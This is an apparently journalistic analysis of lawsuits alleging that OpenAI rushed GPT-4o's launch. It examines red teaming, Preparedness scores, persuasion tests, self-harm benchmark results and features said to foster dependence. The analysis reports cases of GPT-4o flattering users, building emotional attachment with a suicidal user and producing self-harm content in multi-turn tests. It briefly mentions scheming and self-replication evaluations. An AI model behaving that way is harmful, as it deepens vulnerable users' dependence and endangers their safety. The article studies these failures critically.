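Toner's earlier public remarks, which Edelson PC quotes, are harsher. She accused Altman of "withholding information" and "in some cases outright lying to the board". The lawyers add, in their own words, that these lies concerned "critical safety risks". Toner made the remarks after losing her board seat in November 2023, and she had no inside view of the GPT-4o launch.

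McCauley left the board at the same time. She testified to "buckets of concerns" about Altman, including lies and resistance to oversight, and said that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them. Campbell was still at OpenAI when GPT-4o came out. According to The Mendocino Voice, she said that the company had turned from research towards products and that its new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. Her team had been especially worried about a few companies controlling too much of the world's AI capability, a concern largely unrelated to what chatbots tell lonely teenagers.

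Lines's lawyers write that the board fired Altman in 2023 "over safety concerns". Toner listed the grounds as a lack of "honesty and candor" and "resistance to board oversight". These relate to safety because the directors depended on Altman to tell them about risks, but the board did not fire him for releasing a product that it thought would hurt users.

The New Yorker investigation covers much of the same history. Its main documents are memos by Sutskever and notes by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 to co-found its rival Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the magazine's description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Farrow and Marantz wrote that neither the memos nor the notes contain a "smoking gun".

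Mowshowitz quotes the article at length, but none of the passages he chose is about GPT-4o's release. One describes an exchange in February 2024, three months before the launch, about Altman's plan for a vast chip-making venture. After the press revealed the plan, Altman told a staff meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in". Leike sent him a message urging him not to suggest falsely that they had approved it.

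Most of these witnesses were under oath, and their accounts largely agree. Sutskever and Murati also have interests of their own, since both run AI companies that could compete with OpenAI. Musk, whose lawyers called for much of the evidence, runs one too.

The testimony is useful to the plaintiffs mainly as evidence of a pattern. But American courts generally do not let a party prove what someone did on one occasion by showing that he behaved badly on others, with exceptions for matters such as knowledge or a common plan. A lawyer can still challenge a witness's honesty, so Sutskever's and Murati's accounts may matter most if Altman testifies about the spring of 2024 and a jury has to decide whether to believe him.

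### The missing warning about sycophancy

The November plaintiffs' lawyers claimed in their November 2025 press release that there were internal warnings that GPT-4o was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. This goes beyond claiming a general decline in safety. A warning could support the lawyers' claim only if it dated from before 13 May 2024 and concerned the model's effects on its users.

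In their accounts of the launch, neither Edelson PC nor Lines's lawyers quote an internal warning that a chatbot flattered people or made them dependent on it. Leike wrote about priorities and compute, and Saunders about haste. The reports of the Musk trial by Reuters, Khaleej Times, The Mendocino Voice and Piedmont Exedra don't mention such a warning either. The witnesses in those reports talk about Altman, the board, and the release of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo.

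Edelson PC allege that OpenAI's executives understood that "emotional attachment features" would endanger minors and other vulnerable users without safeguards, and launched GPT-4o anyway. They give no source for this. They are more specific about internal reports and testing data, which they say recorded steeply rising numbers of conversations about self-harm, psychosis and other mental-health crises, but they plead this only on information and belief. They date the rise to the period after OpenAI changed its Model Spec in May 2024, which would mean that OpenAI learned of the danger while it was selling the product.

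The lawyers at Edelson PC show the same uncertainty about ChatGPT's safeguards, which can weaken over a long conversation. They write that OpenAI either discovered this in its shortened tests and released the model anyway, or "learned it in the ensuing months", and they evidently do not know which. The later date might be enough for the Raines' case. Adam began to use ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, so a danger that OpenAI discovered that autumn and did not address would be closer to his death than anything that happened in May. But a discovery after the launch would not make the press release's claim about the launch true.

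OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, published in August 2024, comes closer to a warning. OpenAI reported in it that some early testers had used language suggesting they were forming a bond with the model. The testing began before the launch and continued after it, and the card does not date the observation. Nor does the observation show that an employee told executives to wait. OpenAI has acknowledged that testers had doubts about the model's manner, but those doubts concerned an update in April 2025, nearly a year after the launch.

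Someone may still have given the warning. A witness who had worried about lonely users in 2024 would have had little occasion to mention it at the Musk trial, because the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, kept AI safety out of the proceedings. Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman* reports that she told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety of AI," and refused to let the court get "sidetracked" into whether AI had damaged society.

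Former staff also had reasons to keep quiet. Lines's lawyers cite a July 2024 Washington Post report that employees had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. The employees alleged that OpenAI had illegally barred staff from telling anyone about safety risks.

The coordinated California cases give the plaintiffs a better chance to find out whether anyone raised GPT-4o's effect on its users. Murati received the safety teams' requests for more time, and Campbell worked on AI risk at OpenAI throughout the launch, so both could answer that question. The red teamers' reports from March to May 2024 would be better evidence than either person's memory, because a tester who found the model too eager to please would most likely have recorded it there.

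## What GPT-4o was tested for before release, and what it was not

The GPT-4o system card is the fullest account of what OpenAI's staff and the red teamers tested, unless the red teamers' own reports come out in discovery. OpenAI published it on 8 August 2024, almost three months after the launch.

Much of the card is about spoken conversation, which OpenAI had not yet released in May. The Raines' lawyers quote typed messages, and OpenAI relied largely on earlier work for typed conversation. It reported in a footnote that it had also evaluated text and images and found no risks beyond those it had already described for GPT-4.

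The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) listed kinds of harmful content that people could get from an early version of GPT-4 by deliberately probing it, starting with "Advice or encouragement for self harm behaviors". By the time OpenAI released GPT-4o, it had known for more than a year that a model of this kind could produce such material, and it had trained its models to refuse.

### Red teaming in four phases

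Red teamers can test a chatbot with single prompts or with whole conversations. In a single-turn test, the tester sends one prompt and judges one reply. In a multi-turn test, the conversation continues, and each new reply depends partly on what came before. OpenAI used both kinds with GPT-4o:

| Phase | Outside testers | What they tested | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early versions, still in development | Single-turn |
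| 2 | 30 | Versions with early safety measures | Single-turn and multi-turn |
| 3 | 65 | Later versions and release candidates | Multi-turn |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates, using voice mode in the iPhone app | Multi-turn, in real time |

OpenAI said the programme ran from early March to late June 2024 but did not date the individual phases. The first phase almost certainly came before the launch on 13 May. Much of the fourth probably came after it, because the testers were using a voice mode that OpenAI had not yet released. The date of the third phase matters most for the lawsuits. If it began after 13 May, the only multi-turn red teaming before the launch was whatever part of the second phase used longer conversations.

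The testers' broad brief included self-harm, misinformation and "anthropomorphism risks", meaning the risks of people treating the model as human, such as unhealthy attachment. Some testers had backgrounds in psychology, healthcare or child safety and could therefore have recognised such an attachment.

But OpenAI asked them to concentrate on the risks that audio introduced, and it used their findings to build scored tests. The published results cover whether the model imitated a user's voice, identified speakers, treated accents equally, guessed at personal traits from a voice, or produced content that OpenAI prohibits. None of these tests scored how the model behaved towards someone who was becoming attached to it.

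The red teamers' finding closest to the delusions described in the lawsuits was that they could get GPT-4o to repeat false information aloud and invent conspiracy theories. Some worried that this would be more persuasive in speech than in text. However, these testers were trying to make the model misbehave. Their tests differ from the case of a user who sincerely believes something false and wants help thinking it through, because nothing in that user's request looks like an attack.

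### The four catastrophic-risk scores

The Preparedness Framework tests were the ones OpenAI's staff had to finish in about a week. OpenAI wrote that it ran them "throughout model training and development, including a final sweep before model launch". If so, the rushed week was the last round of a longer series, which makes the schedule look somewhat better than the complaints suggest. The framework had four categories:

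- **Cybersecurity, rated low.** OpenAI set the model 172 tasks from hacking competitions. With ten attempts at each, it solved 19% of the high-school tasks, none of the college tasks and 1% of the professional ones.
- **Biological threats, rated low.** Experts and novices answered questions about creating a biological threat. OpenAI randomly assigned them help from the internet, from GPT-4o, or from a special version of the model that did not refuse dangerous questions. This was the part of a wider category, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, for which the card gives a score.
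- **Model autonomy, rated low.** OpenAI tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. It failed all 100 trials, although it completed some of the steps.
- **Persuasion, rated medium.** OpenAI measured how far the model could shift people's political opinions, and its text version came out just above the line between low and medium.

A model's overall rating is the highest of its four scores, so GPT-4o's persuasion score alone made it a "medium" risk, the highest rating at which OpenAI could release it.

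Two outside organisations also assessed the model, but only after OpenAI had released the text version, so neither assessment could have influenced the decision to launch on 13 May. METR gave GPT-4o 86 long tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity, and found no significant improvement over GPT-4. (The web edition of the card gives the number as 77.) Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, tested for "scheming", meaning an AI gaming the people or systems that oversee it. It concluded that GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming.

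The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeats the allegation about the short test week, but running these tests for longer would have taught OpenAI very little about flattery. Extra time would have helped someone like Alice Carrier only if OpenAI had used it to run different tests, or if a red teamer had found the problem by chance.

### The persuasion test and the dispute over its result

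Of the four categories, only persuasion concerned the model's effect on the user's mind, so it is the most relevant to the lawsuits.

For the text test, OpenAI had GPT-4o write articles and act as a chatbot on political topics, including abortion, immigration and the minimum wage. OpenAI then compared how much the AI text and articles by professional writers changed participants' opinions. The AI text was not more persuasive overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. Under thresholds OpenAI had set in advance, this result put the text version marginally into "medium".

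For voice, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states where the Senate race was not close. Some listened to a recorded clip and others had a conversation, in each case with either GPT-4o or a human speaker. It then measured the change in their party preferences in a hypothetical contest. The web edition of the card gives the size of each effect:

| Participants heard | Shift straight afterwards | Shift one week later |
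|---|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4o | 5.74% | 0.82% |
| A conversation with a person | 8.85% | 1.78% |
| A clip voiced by GPT-4o | 6.08% | −0.72% |
| A clip voiced by a person | 7.82% | 1.19% |

OpenAI tested how much GPT-4o's voice version could shift people's political opinions. Its conversations shifted opinions 65% as much as conversations with humans did, and its audio clips shifted them 78% as much as clips recorded by humans. Almost all of the effect had disappeared a week later. OpenAI rated the voice version low risk for persuasion.

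The experiment was careful, but it measured something quite different from what the plaintiffs describe. Each participant had one short exposure to a political message, while Adam Raine talked to ChatGPT for months, and the lawyers complain that it agreed with him. A sycophantic chatbot makes users more certain of the opinions they already hold, so a test that counts changes of mind could easily give it a low score.

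The persuasion rating was later disputed inside OpenAI. An anonymous source told Kahn and colleagues that a safety researcher found after the launch that GPT-4o seemed to exceed the company's threshold for persuasion. The researcher told coworkers that the risk might really be "high". OpenAI's own rules would have barred the release of a model with that rating.

OpenAI answered that the higher ratings came from "a methodological flaw" in the later tests and did not reflect the model's actual risk. It stood by the medium rating and said that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely since May, which gave it confidence in its assessment.

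OpenAI's reply confirms that tests after the launch produced higher ratings, so the two sides disagree only about what those ratings meant. A flaw in the method is plausible because the published text result was only just above "low", and a true jump from there to "high" would be large. But Kahn and colleagues do not report what the flaw was. OpenAI mentioned neither the higher ratings nor a flawed test in its system card, though the researcher may have found the problem after the card came out. The point about hundreds of millions of users is weak, because people who have been manipulated may not know it, and the number of users doesn't show how many the model influenced.

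On 15 April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the company would no longer assess models for this risk before release. Instead, it would rely on its terms of service, which restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and on monitoring how people used the models after release.

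Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics at several policy institutes, told Goldman and Kahn that the decision ignored context. She argued that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to some people, including children and people who know little about AI. Her criticism was the closest to the claims in the later lawsuits. An anonymous safety researcher at another organisation thought the change was reasonable. He said that persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and a less clear-cut risk than a chemical or biological attack.

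He has a point about propaganda, where the danger comes from a user who breaks the rules and whom OpenAI can ban. Terms of service do much less to protect someone the chatbot itself is misleading, because that person hasn't broken any rule.

Another change in the same update may matter more to the lawsuits. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, meaning models that a developer has trained further. OpenAI had been fine-tuning GPT-4o since its launch. Goldman and Kahn do not report whether the old requirement had led OpenAI to test any of those updates.

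### Sycophancy, delusion and distress

The system card contains no scores for sycophancy, for how GPT-4o responded to a user with delusions, or for how it behaved in a long conversation with someone in distress. OpenAI discussed emotional reliance as a possible effect that it intended to study further, but did not measure it.

OpenAI may have run tests that it left out of the system card. That seems unlikely for tests it considered important, since the card includes results as specific as GPT-4o's reading comprehension in Hausa and Yoruba. More likely, the company did not yet have tests of this kind.

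OpenAI's later publications support the same conclusion. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that the company was still working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. On 3 October, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model after consulting more than 170 mental health experts, and it created new sets of test conversations for the update.

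OpenAI reported that the 15 August version of GPT-5 gave acceptable replies in 50.7% of its tests on emotional reliance, and the October version in 97.6%. On mental health, the score rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. The company cautioned that the tests were new and might change. It later described the set they came from as "deliberately created to be difficult", so the August scores do not measure how often GPT-5 handled such conversations badly in ordinary use.

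The plaintiffs can argue from these figures that the problem was fixable, since OpenAI corrected most of the failures within about seven weeks of the August version. The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because OpenAI developed the tests and the update together, and a model tends to do well on the problems its developers had in mind. Even so, the figures are evidence that emotional reliance can be measured, though they don't show that OpenAI had the means to measure it in spring 2024.

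OpenAI took even longer to introduce tests that resemble Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT. Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant, more than a year and a half after GPT-4o, it added tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

### The perfect score for self-harm

OpenAI did test GPT-4o's replies on self-harm. In an appendix to the GPT-4o card, it reported results from its existing text safety tests, which it had also converted into speech. An automated classifier judged whether each reply was unsafe. The self-harm score was 1.0, meaning 100% of replies were acceptable, both for the text model then in use and for the new voice model in text and audio.

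The overall safety score differs between the two editions of the card. It is 95% for text and 93% for audio in the body of the PDF, but 99% and 100% in the web edition, which matches the appendix in both. The self-harm score is the same everywhere.

A year later, the Raines' lawyers used a second score to challenge the first. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) reported that they alleged in the original complaint that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o "almost entirely through isolated, one-off prompts" and that this had "manufactured the illusion of perfect safety scores".

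In the amended complaint, Edelson PC cite the GPT-5 system card, dated 7 August 2025. They write that GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions when OpenAI tested it with single prompts, but only 73.5% with multi-turn conversations.

Both figures also appear in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published two days earlier for a pair of models that anyone can download. That card explains the tests in more detail and compares four models:

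| Model | Older test: self-harm | Harder test: self-harm instructions | Harder test: self-harm intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 73.5% | 84.9% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 90.1% | 86.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.5% | 91.0% | 95.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.4% | 89.9% | 89.3% |

GPT-4o's 73.5% score on self-harm instructions is the share of its replies that did not break OpenAI's safety policy, as judged by another language model. The other 26.5% contained something GPT-4o should not have produced. The lawyers understate this evidence when they describe the score as GPT-4o's success rate at "identifying" self-harm instructions, because producing such content is worse than failing to recognise a dangerous request.

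In other respects they overstate the comparison, because the two tests differ in difficulty as well as conversation length. OpenAI wrote that it had designed the newer test "specifically to be more challenging" and expected lower scores. Some of the drop from 100% to 73.5% therefore comes from harder questions, and OpenAI has not published figures that separate this effect from that of conversation length.

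All four models faced the same conversations, so the difficulty of the test does not explain why GPT-4o did so much worse than the others. On self-harm instructions, it failed more than two and a half times as often as o4-mini, though on self-harm intent it was only slightly behind o4-mini. The other three are reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and this may help them notice where a conversation is going.

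It is also unclear which version of GPT-4o OpenAI tested, because the model card's table labels it only "GPT-4o". In the much later card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI said that its scores for earlier models came from the latest versions of those models. If it did the same in August 2025, the 73.5% is a score for that summer's GPT-4o, after more than a year of updates, and not for the model launched in May 2024 or any version that Adam Raine used before his death in April 2025. Those earlier versions could have been better or worse.

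The claim that OpenAI tested "almost entirely" with one-off prompts fits the scored safety tests, since OpenAI described its newer test as much more multi-turn than the older one. But the claim doesn't fit the red teaming, where at least 65 people held multi-turn conversations with GPT-4o in each of the last two phases. Red teaming of this sort finds problems but cannot by itself show how often they occur. OpenAI could therefore have heard about failures in longer conversations from its red teamers and still have had no failure rate to weigh against the launch date.

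The lawyers go further and allege that OpenAI "actively concealed" the danger. To support that claim, they would need evidence that the company had seen worse results in longer conversations and withheld them. The published cards don't provide that evidence, and OpenAI itself published the 73.5% figure nearly three weeks before the Raines sued.

OpenAI's own explanation for replacing the older test offers a better argument. In August 2025 it wrote that its recent models "saturate this benchmark", meaning they all score so close to 100% that the test can no longer distinguish between them. GPT-4o already had a perfect self-harm score on the tests in the August 2024 card, so OpenAI could have seen then that it needed a harder test.

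### Safeguards in long conversations

On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, a blog post that Edelson PC quote at length. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that some of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. For example, OpenAI wrote, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned intent, but after many messages over a long time, it might give an answer that went against its safeguards.

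This is the most useful statement the plaintiffs have from OpenAI about how its product fails, because it matches what they say happened to Adam. It is limited as evidence about the launch because OpenAI was writing about ChatGPT in general, after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default, and said only that it had learned of the weakness "over time". Fortune (2025) reported that the same post claimed GPT-5 had made significant progress in reducing sycophancy and avoiding emotional reliance.

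Long conversations increase the chance of an unsafe reply even if the model's safeguards do not weaken. Suppose a model replies unsafely to 0.5% of risky messages and each failure is independent. The chance that it gets through 200 such messages without a failure is 0.995^200, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

The same calculation shows that a perfect test score can prove little. If OpenAI had tested this imaginary model with 200 single prompts, it would have had a 37% chance of seeing no failures and recording a score of 100%. OpenAI did not publish how many self-harm prompts GPT-4o's perfect score was based on. It also rounded the scores in the 2024 appendix to two decimal places, so the failure rate behind a 1.0 could be as high as 0.5%.

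Adam Raine used ChatGPT heavily enough for failure rates like these to matter. Edelson PC alleges that he and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day. Most messages in such a chat are not risky, so the daily total exaggerates the danger. But the firm also alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages in his chats for self-harm. If each had a 0.5% chance of leading to an unsafe reply, the chance of at least one unsafe reply would be about 85%.

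Real failures are unlikely to be independent, however. A language model's replies depend on the earlier conversation, so once it has gone along with something it should have refused, it is more likely to do so again. A determined user can also rephrase a question until one version works.

The risk is higher if failures become more common as a conversation goes on. A model that fails on 0.5% of risky messages has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 200 of them. If the failure rate rises to 2% for the second 100, that chance rises to about 92%. OpenAI described this kind of weakening in its blog post.

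Failures could also cluster in a few conversations, which would lower the risk for most users and make it much higher for some. Suppose nine conversations in ten are safe, and in the tenth the model fails 5% of the time. The average failure rate is still 0.5%. Over 200 risky messages, only about 10% of users would see an unsafe reply, but each of them would see about ten. A test made of single prompts could miss this pattern if the failures depended on what the user and the model had already said.

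## The features said to blur the line between human and machine

Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT grew very long. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, his parents' lawyers at Edelson PC say that OpenAI gave GPT-4o features "specifically intended to deepen user dependency and maximize session duration". The lawyers for Kristie Carrier, Alice's mother, use almost the same words.

This accusation combines three claims: that GPT-4o had these features, that they make some people depend on it, and that OpenAI chose them for that purpose. Chat logs can show that the features existed, but showing that they cause dependence requires experiments, and showing why OpenAI chose them requires evidence of what its managers wanted.

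### Memory

A language model does not retain one conversation when it starts the next. ChatGPT's memory feature compensates for this by saving details that a user mentions and supplying them to the model in later conversations. Someone who describes a breakup in March can get a reply in May that takes it into account.

Edelson PC describes memory as a new feature that arrived "through GPT-4o". Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing Kristie Carrier, dates it to September 2024, four months after the launch. OpenAI began testing memory with a small share of users in February 2024, before GPT-4o's hurried launch in May, and most people probably got it in September, so the launch had little to do with the feature.

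OpenAI switched memory on by default, and according to the complaints, neither Adam nor Alice changed the setting. Tech Justice Law lists stronger memory among the updates OpenAI made between April and July 2025. These updates came too late to matter much in Adam's case, but they coincided with the last months of Alice's life.

Both sets of lawyers say that GPT-4o used its memory to build a "comprehensive psychiatric profile" of the user and hold their attention with it. The Carrier complaint gives an example from May 2025, when GPT-4o asked Alice whether she wanted to feel "temporarily wanted" or to be loved in the long term. The lawyers say this played on insecurities she had shared earlier. But the question is generic enough that GPT-4o could have produced it without a saved note. ChatGPT's saved notes about her would be better evidence.

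The Carrier lawyers also blame OpenAI for making too little use of what it stored. They write that Alice expressed suicidal thoughts about 41 times between January 2024 and July 2025, and that this should have led someone to intervene. Here they object to how OpenAI used the chatbot's memory rather than to the memory itself, since a chatbot without it would have been even less able to detect the pattern.

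### First-person empathy

Both complaints quote GPT-4o using phrases such as "I understand" and "I'm here for you". Language models learn phrases like these from human writing, where people often comfort each other. Post-training then affects how often a model uses them and in what tone.

Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, wrote in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* (June 2025), an essay on the company's approach, that how "alive" a model feels is "in many ways within our influence". She said it depends on which examples OpenAI reinforces, what tone it prefers and what boundaries it sets, but that a model's behaviour also includes unintended results of those decisions. Given her essay, it is hard for OpenAI to call GPT-4o's empathetic manner an accident, though the company could still say it did not intend a particular reply.

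ChatGPT had this manner before GPT-4o. Alice Carrier started using it in November 2023, when it ran on an older model, GPT-3.5. By March 2024, two months before GPT-4o came out, she was telling it she felt lonely and unloved, and it had told her it was available whenever she needed "someone to talk to".

Her mother's lawyers acknowledge this history, writing that Alice relied on ChatGPT emotionally throughout 2024 and that it continued to reply appropriately until updates changed it. This account supports their case against the later updates but weakens the claim that the launch of GPT-4o created the danger.

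The replies they quote from 2025 are much more intimate. On 1 June, after Alice had written about ending her life, GPT-4o told her that she needed someone to sit in the darkness with her and added, "Let me be that person." A month later, in a conversation about her partner, it wrote, "You remember what actually happened. So do I."

Jang's essay appeared between those two replies. She wrote that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT's default personality to be warm "without seeking to form emotional bonds with the user", and did not want the model to present itself as having feelings or desires. GPT-4o's replies to Alice plainly did not meet that standard. The essay does mention that models failed to follow OpenAI's guidance, but in the opposite direction. When asked whether they were conscious, they often just said no instead of discussing the uncertainty.

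*OpenAI's high-minded approach to AI-human relationships ignores reality*, in TechRadar, objected that people already felt intimate with AI. Jang did not deny this, and wrote that a chatbot's steady attention could meet real needs for someone lonely or upset, and that widespread reliance on it might change what people expect of each other.

### Voice and the film *Her*

ChatGPT's older voice mode turned the user's speech into text, sent it to a language model and read the reply aloud. Advanced Voice Mode, which OpenAI demonstrated at the GPT-4o launch and released later, uses a single model that takes in and produces sound. OpenAI reported in the system card that GPT-4o answered speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person does in conversation. OpenAI also warned that a human-like voice could lead people to trust the model more than they should.

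The launch publicity invited comparison with *Her*, a 2013 film in which a lonely man falls in love with an AI assistant voiced by Scarlett Johansson. On launch day, Altman posted the single word "her" on X. Users soon said one of the voices, Sky, sounded like Johansson. According to Quartz, OpenAI paused Sky and said it was not meant to imitate her. Johansson, who had declined to work with Altman, said she was "shocked, angered, and in disbelief".

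The Carrier lawyers cite Altman's remarks in September 2023 that the film was "incredibly prophetic" and had "more than a little bit inspired" OpenAI. They conclude that he "admitted that these human-like design choices were purposeful".

That overstates the remark. Altman said a film about emotional attachment to an AI had influenced his company, which is uncomfortable for OpenAI given what happened later. But in the quoted words he did not mention memory, expressions of empathy or keeping people in a conversation. The film is also better evidence about voice than about text, and the messages the lawyers quote from Adam's and Alice's chats are typed.

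### Invitations to keep talking, at any hour

GPT-4o often ended its replies with an offer or a question. Edelson PC calls this "algorithmic insistence on multi-turn engagement" and quotes "I'm here if you want to talk more" as an example from Adam's chats. The Carrier lawyers say every message to Alice ended with an invitation to continue, even those that gave her a crisis number.

Offers to continue are a pattern in the model's writing that post-training can strengthen or weaken, whereas memory is a separate function that OpenAI switched on at a particular time. Neither complaint gives a starting date for the offers, but Edelson PC describe them in Adam's chats from the autumn of 2024, when he was still asking mostly about schoolwork and his interests.

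Offering to explain a geometry problem further is ordinary helpfulness, but the same habit is more dangerous when a suicidal person should be calling someone else. The habit has at least two possible explanations besides a wish for longer sessions. OpenAI may have trained the model to be helpful in general, and its written instructions for users in crisis told the model not to quit the conversation. To show that OpenAI wanted longer sessions, the plaintiffs would need evidence such as rating guidelines that rewarded replies ending with these offers.

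Constant availability is older still, dating from ChatGPT's launch in 2022. In *Emotional Reliance on AI*, Cheong, Chen and colleagues at Princeton write that people form bonds with chatbots that are "always available and nonjudgmental". Edelson PC allege that Adam's use of ChatGPT rose from less than an hour a day in December 2024 to an average of 3.7 hours a day by March 2025, and that he often used it past two in the morning.

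OpenAI could have interrupted such sessions. On 4 August 2025 it introduced a pop-up message that told users they had been chatting for a while and asked if it was a good time for a break. One of the two buttons was labelled "Keep chatting". The measure is mild and does not look as though it would have been difficult to add a year earlier.

Texas has also sued OpenAI and alleges that the chatbot is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

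### What OpenAI wrote about attachment in 2024

OpenAI included a separate passage on emotional reliance in the system card of August 2024. It quoted one remark from a tester who seemed to have bonded with the model, "This is our last day together." OpenAI said such cases appeared harmless but wanted to study their effects over longer periods. It suggested that friendships with an AI might reduce people's need for human company, which could help lonely people but harm healthy relationships.

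The sentence about testers is weak evidence of danger, because someone who writes "This is our last day together" at the end of a testing project may be joking or being polite.

OpenAI's comment on memory is more useful to the plaintiffs. In a document published the month before Adam began to use ChatGPT regularly, it wrote that a model which stores key details and brings them up again creates "both a compelling product experience and the potential for over-reliance and dependence". OpenAI therefore knew that memory might foster dependence and still left the feature on by default. It did make the warning public, but the document was technical and few teenagers or parents would read it.

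OpenAI also had more material from its testers than the card quotes. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues say they designed software to detect emotional content in chats, partly using data from GPT-4o's red teamers. Those records would show how strong the signs of attachment were and when they first appeared.

### How people actually used ChatGPT

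The work by Phang and colleagues was half of a joint project between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The partners announced it in March 2025 in *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* and wrote that ChatGPT "isn't designed to replace or mimic human relationships". OpenAI employees worked on both halves, so the research was not independent of the company.

Phang and colleagues used software to check more than 3 million conversations for 25 signs of emotional engagement, including expressions of affection, requests for support and pet names. This meant that no person had to read the conversations. They focused on heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode and followed about 6,000 of them for up to three months.

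Most of these heavy users rarely or never showed any given sign. In the top tenth, the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. The researchers also received 4,076 replies to a survey. Only a minority of respondents regarded ChatGPT as a friend, and those who did had more emotional conversations with it.

An average across all users would therefore reveal little about the people in the lawsuits. A product can strongly affect a small share of its users and leave nearly everyone else unaffected. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users at the time, so even a small share could be a very large number of people. But the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT had made those users emotional or whether they had come to it because they were already emotional. They acknowledged that events in a user's life could equally explain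 a change.

In a separate sample of about 400,000 conversations, most signs of emotional engagement were three to ten times as common in spoken chats as in typed ones. When the researchers later assigned people to use voice or text at random, they found no clear difference of this kind. The earlier difference probably arose because people looking for emotional contact chose voice.

### The randomised trial

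Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment, the other half of the project, in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked adults to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of ChatGPT: text, a professional voice, or a more emotionally engaging voice. They also assigned each person one of three kinds of conversation: personal topics, non-personal topics, or anything the participant liked. That made nine groups of about 109 people each.

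Participants answered questionnaires on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive or "problematic" use. The table gives the main regression coefficients, which estimate differences in each outcome after adjusting for starting scores, age and gender. The first three rows also adjust for daily time on the chatbot. Loneliness scores range from 1 to 4 and dependence scores from 1 to 5.

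| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional voice, against text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice, against text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics, against free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

These results appear to weaken the plaintiffs' case, though all the effects are small. For the same amount of use, people who talked to the more engaging voice were less dependent than people who typed. Participants who were most dependent at the start also improved more with the engaging voice than with text.

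The plaintiffs allege, however, that human-like features keep people talking and that long use then makes them dependent. Adjusting for time leaves out this effect because it compares people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time.

People assigned to the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes of use a day, compared with 5.56 for the professional voice and 4.35 for text. Comparing the two voices is fairer, because speaking and typing take different amounts of time, and the difference between them is about 11%. This is some evidence that a warmer manner makes people stay a little longer.

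It is less certain whether spending more time with the chatbot makes people dependent, because Fang and colleagues did not assign anyone to heavy use. People who chose to spend more time with it were lonelier and more dependent by the end and saw less of other people. The correlation between time spent and the change in people's social lives was −0.217, so time accounts for about 5% of the variation. People with less active social lives at the start also used the chatbot slightly more, so a less active social life may be partly a cause of heavier use rather than a result of it.

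Phang and colleagues applied their software to the trial conversations and found that ordinary typed GPT-4o showed more emotional signs in its replies than even the engaging voice did, so the text group was not a neutral baseline either. The finding is relevant to the lawsuits because Adam and Alice used ordinary typed GPT-4o. The table shows that text users ended up more dependent than voice users, and they were also the ones receiving the more emotional replies. That fits the plaintiffs' theory, although text and voice differ in many other ways.

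The trial had no group without a chatbot. Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but the researchers could not rule out the holidays or the season as the cause. They also left memory available in every group, so they could not measure its effect. Neither half of the project compared GPT-4o with an earlier model or a competitor's chatbot, so the research cannot establish whether GPT-4o was worse than the alternatives.

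The people in the trial were also very different from Adam Raine. Their average age was about 40, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, about an eighth of Adam's alleged 3.7 hours. The effects at his level of use could be far larger than any in the table, but it would be hard to test this ethically in an experiment, especially on a suicidal teenager.

Phang and colleagues concluded that they had not clearly linked specific features to the harms associated with human-like AI. Heavy use and dependence occur together, and a warmer manner may somewhat increase the time people spend with a chatbot, but the researchers did not show that memory or expressions of empathy made users dependent.

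### Why OpenAI chose these features

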